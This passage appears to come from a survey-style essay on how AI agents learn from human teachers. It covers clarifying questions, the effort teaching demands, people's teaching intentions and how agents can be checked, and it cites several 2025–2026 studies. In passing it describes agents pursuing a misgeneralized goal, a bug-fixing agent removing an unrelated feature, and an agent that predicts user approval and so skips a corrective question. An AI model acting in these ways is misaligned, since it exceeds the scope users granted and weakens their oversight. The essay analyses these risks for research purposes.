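Designers could instead try to correct the goal before deployment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) assumes that once designers have identified situations where the true goal and the wrong one lead to different behaviour, they can train the agent in those situations and the reward there is reliable. The paper cites the mentor study as an alternative for cases where no such situation is available before deployment.

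Language models can ask questions in words, but they differ greatly in how often they do. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on simulated office work with missing information, running 100 sessions with each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came about halfway through the work on average.

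Asking more often is not always better. In *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials where it asked anything, as judged by another model. Gemini models were the most likely to ask for too little, in 31% of the trials where they asked anything.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that training can improve this judgment. Each of its programming and database tasks has three to five gaps that the agent discovers as it works, each needing its own question. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for finding the gaps and asking precise questions, improved at both and completed more tasks. This training requires designers to know where the gaps are. An agent with a complete but mistaken idea of its goal may not find any gap to ask about.

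### Measuring a teacher's effort

Most of these comparisons count requests, or give each a fixed weight. But a teacher might need 2 seconds to give a score, 15 seconds to type a sentence and 3 minutes to give a demonstration. Then 90 scores, 12 sentences or one demonstration would each take 3 minutes. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) note in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* that demonstrations take significant effort and may carry more information than the learner needs.

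A study with human teachers shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In *InterPReT*, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026) asked 34 people, most with little or no experience of developing AI, to teach an agent to drive in a racing game. Half only demonstrated, by driving the car with a gamepad, and a neural network learned to imitate them. The other half could also type instructions, such as "Stay within the grey track".

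A language model turned the instructions into a small program that specified which features of the track should affect steering, acceleration and braking. The demonstrations then set the numbers in the program, such as how strongly to steer towards the middle. Everyone could test the agent, add more material and retrain it until they were satisfied.

| Measure (average) | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations and instructions |
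|---|---|---|
| Speed on the training track | 49.6 | 51.5 |
| Demonstrations used, as reported | 9,699 | 5,455 |
| Time to finish teaching | 28.5 minutes | 35.9 minutes |

The agents drove about equally fast on the training track. The group with instructions used 44% fewer demonstrations, a statistically significant difference. The demonstration counts are too large to be laps, so they are probably recorded time steps. At the game's 25 steps per second, the difference would be less than three minutes of driving.

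That group also took seven minutes longer on average, though this difference could have been due to chance. Instructions reduced the number of demonstrations people gave, but the study found no evidence that they saved time. The two groups rated the systems as equally easy to use.

Teaching with instructions took a similar amount of time but produced more robust drivers. On new tracks, from awkward starting positions and with random disturbances to the controls, agents taught this way were faster by about 8 to 11 units.

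If someone typed "go fast" but drove slowly in the demonstration, the agent learned that slow speed as the meaning of "fast". It could not follow an instruction to drive faster than the demonstrations.

### How people teach

One of the original participants taught an agent that drove more slowly than a program that only steered left. Zhu and colleagues excluded this person as an outlier, which is defensible when comparing two methods, but a product for the public would have to cope with such teachers. CEIL's simulated teachers, by contrast, never make mistakes.

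People also do more than supply correct answers. Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan (2021), in *Unpacking Human Teachers’ Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning*, asked 10 people to teach a robot to build walls from coloured blocks in a simulated world. A researcher played the robot, as the participants knew, and followed a script based on how such robots learn. The researchers identified five intentions behind what the teachers said:

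- **Inform:** introduce something new, as in "All these objects are cylinders."
- **Expand:** add to an earlier lesson, for example by scattering the blocks and saying "This is not a blue wall."
- **Evaluate:** test the robot, as in "Is this a wall?"
- **Correct:** repair a gap or mistake in what the robot knows.
- **Revise:** change an instruction that was wrong or unclear.

A learner that treats every sentence as a new instruction would misread several of these. A teacher who asks "Is this a wall?" wants the robot to show what it knows. Another teacher removed a block and invited the robot to complete the wall, to find out whether it had understood the lesson.

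The amount of teaching varied widely. One person finished in 46 turns, counting both sides of the conversation, while another took 223 for the same task. One teacher began with examples of colours and shapes and built up to walls, while another began by demonstrating a whole wall. An average over simulated teachers who all follow the same rule would not show this variation. Participants were thinking aloud, rather than instructing the robot, in 83 of their 576 turns.

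One participant gave an instruction and immediately added "Cancel that." Ramaraj and colleagues note that the robot then has to decide which information, if any, to discard. DAgger keeps every label it has collected, so if a teacher changes her mind, it trains on both her old and new answers. The racing-game system let people delete an instruction or demonstration and retrain the agent, which is a simple fix if they remember what they taught.

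Questions are more burdensome when the person answering is tired. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may not capture human variability and biases, and that the burden on real people can change over time, whereas their study kept it fixed. If the owner would find a question at the end of a long day as burdensome as two minutes of work, the robot should ask about the eggs only when its chance of a mistake is above 10%, instead of 2.5%. The racing-game study did not measure fatigue, but it cites research showing that giving many demonstrations is mentally tiring.

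### Fewer exchanges, fewer checks

An exchange that teaches the learner nothing new can still reveal a misunderstanding. CEIL's teacher responds seven times in the "bake pork" episode, but only once if the learner has mastered the whole task. If each response independently had a 20% chance of exposing a particular misunderstanding, seven responses would have a 79% chance of exposing it.

But the chances are rarely independent. If the coin is always at the end of the level, even a thousand successful runs can't show that an agent is ignoring it. Likewise, the family with the Sunday table would learn more from one question about guests than from any number of Sundays without them. A learner can therefore save its teacher effort and still be checked well, provided the remaining checks distinguish between the likely meanings.

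People may not know which checks those are. In the racing game, participants had to test their agents at least four times and could choose any starting position on the training track. Those who had given instructions expected better driving on that track than the other group did. Their expectations for new tracks were not significantly higher, even though their agents drove better there.

A short request can also move the teacher's work from explaining to checking. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, argue that stating a goal is not enough, because the agent may misunderstand or ignore it. In their example, an agent fixing a bug in a program might remove an unrelated feature, or produce a fix so convoluted that it takes a long time to review. If the user spends ten seconds on the request and half an hour on the review, writing a short request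 has saved them little time.

The agent can make checking easier by stating its plan before it acts, as CEIL's learner does with its intentions and Rosie does with its guess about a goal. It can also predict what the user would say. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* lets its programming agent correct a draft if the predicted reply reveals a mistake about known requirements. But the agent must not treat a predicted reply as confirmation, because an agent with the wrong goal could predict the user's approval and skip the question that would have corrected it. If the draft depends on an unknown requirement, the agent has to ask the user.

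The success of random requests in CoinRun suggests another safeguard: having the agent make a few checks however confident it is. If a robot asked a 30-second question after one task in 20, it would add an average of 1.5 seconds per task. However, the CoinRun mentor already knew how to get the coin and supplied the right action whenever asked. A person answering a routine "Is this right?" about a table correctly set for four would have no reason to mention guests.
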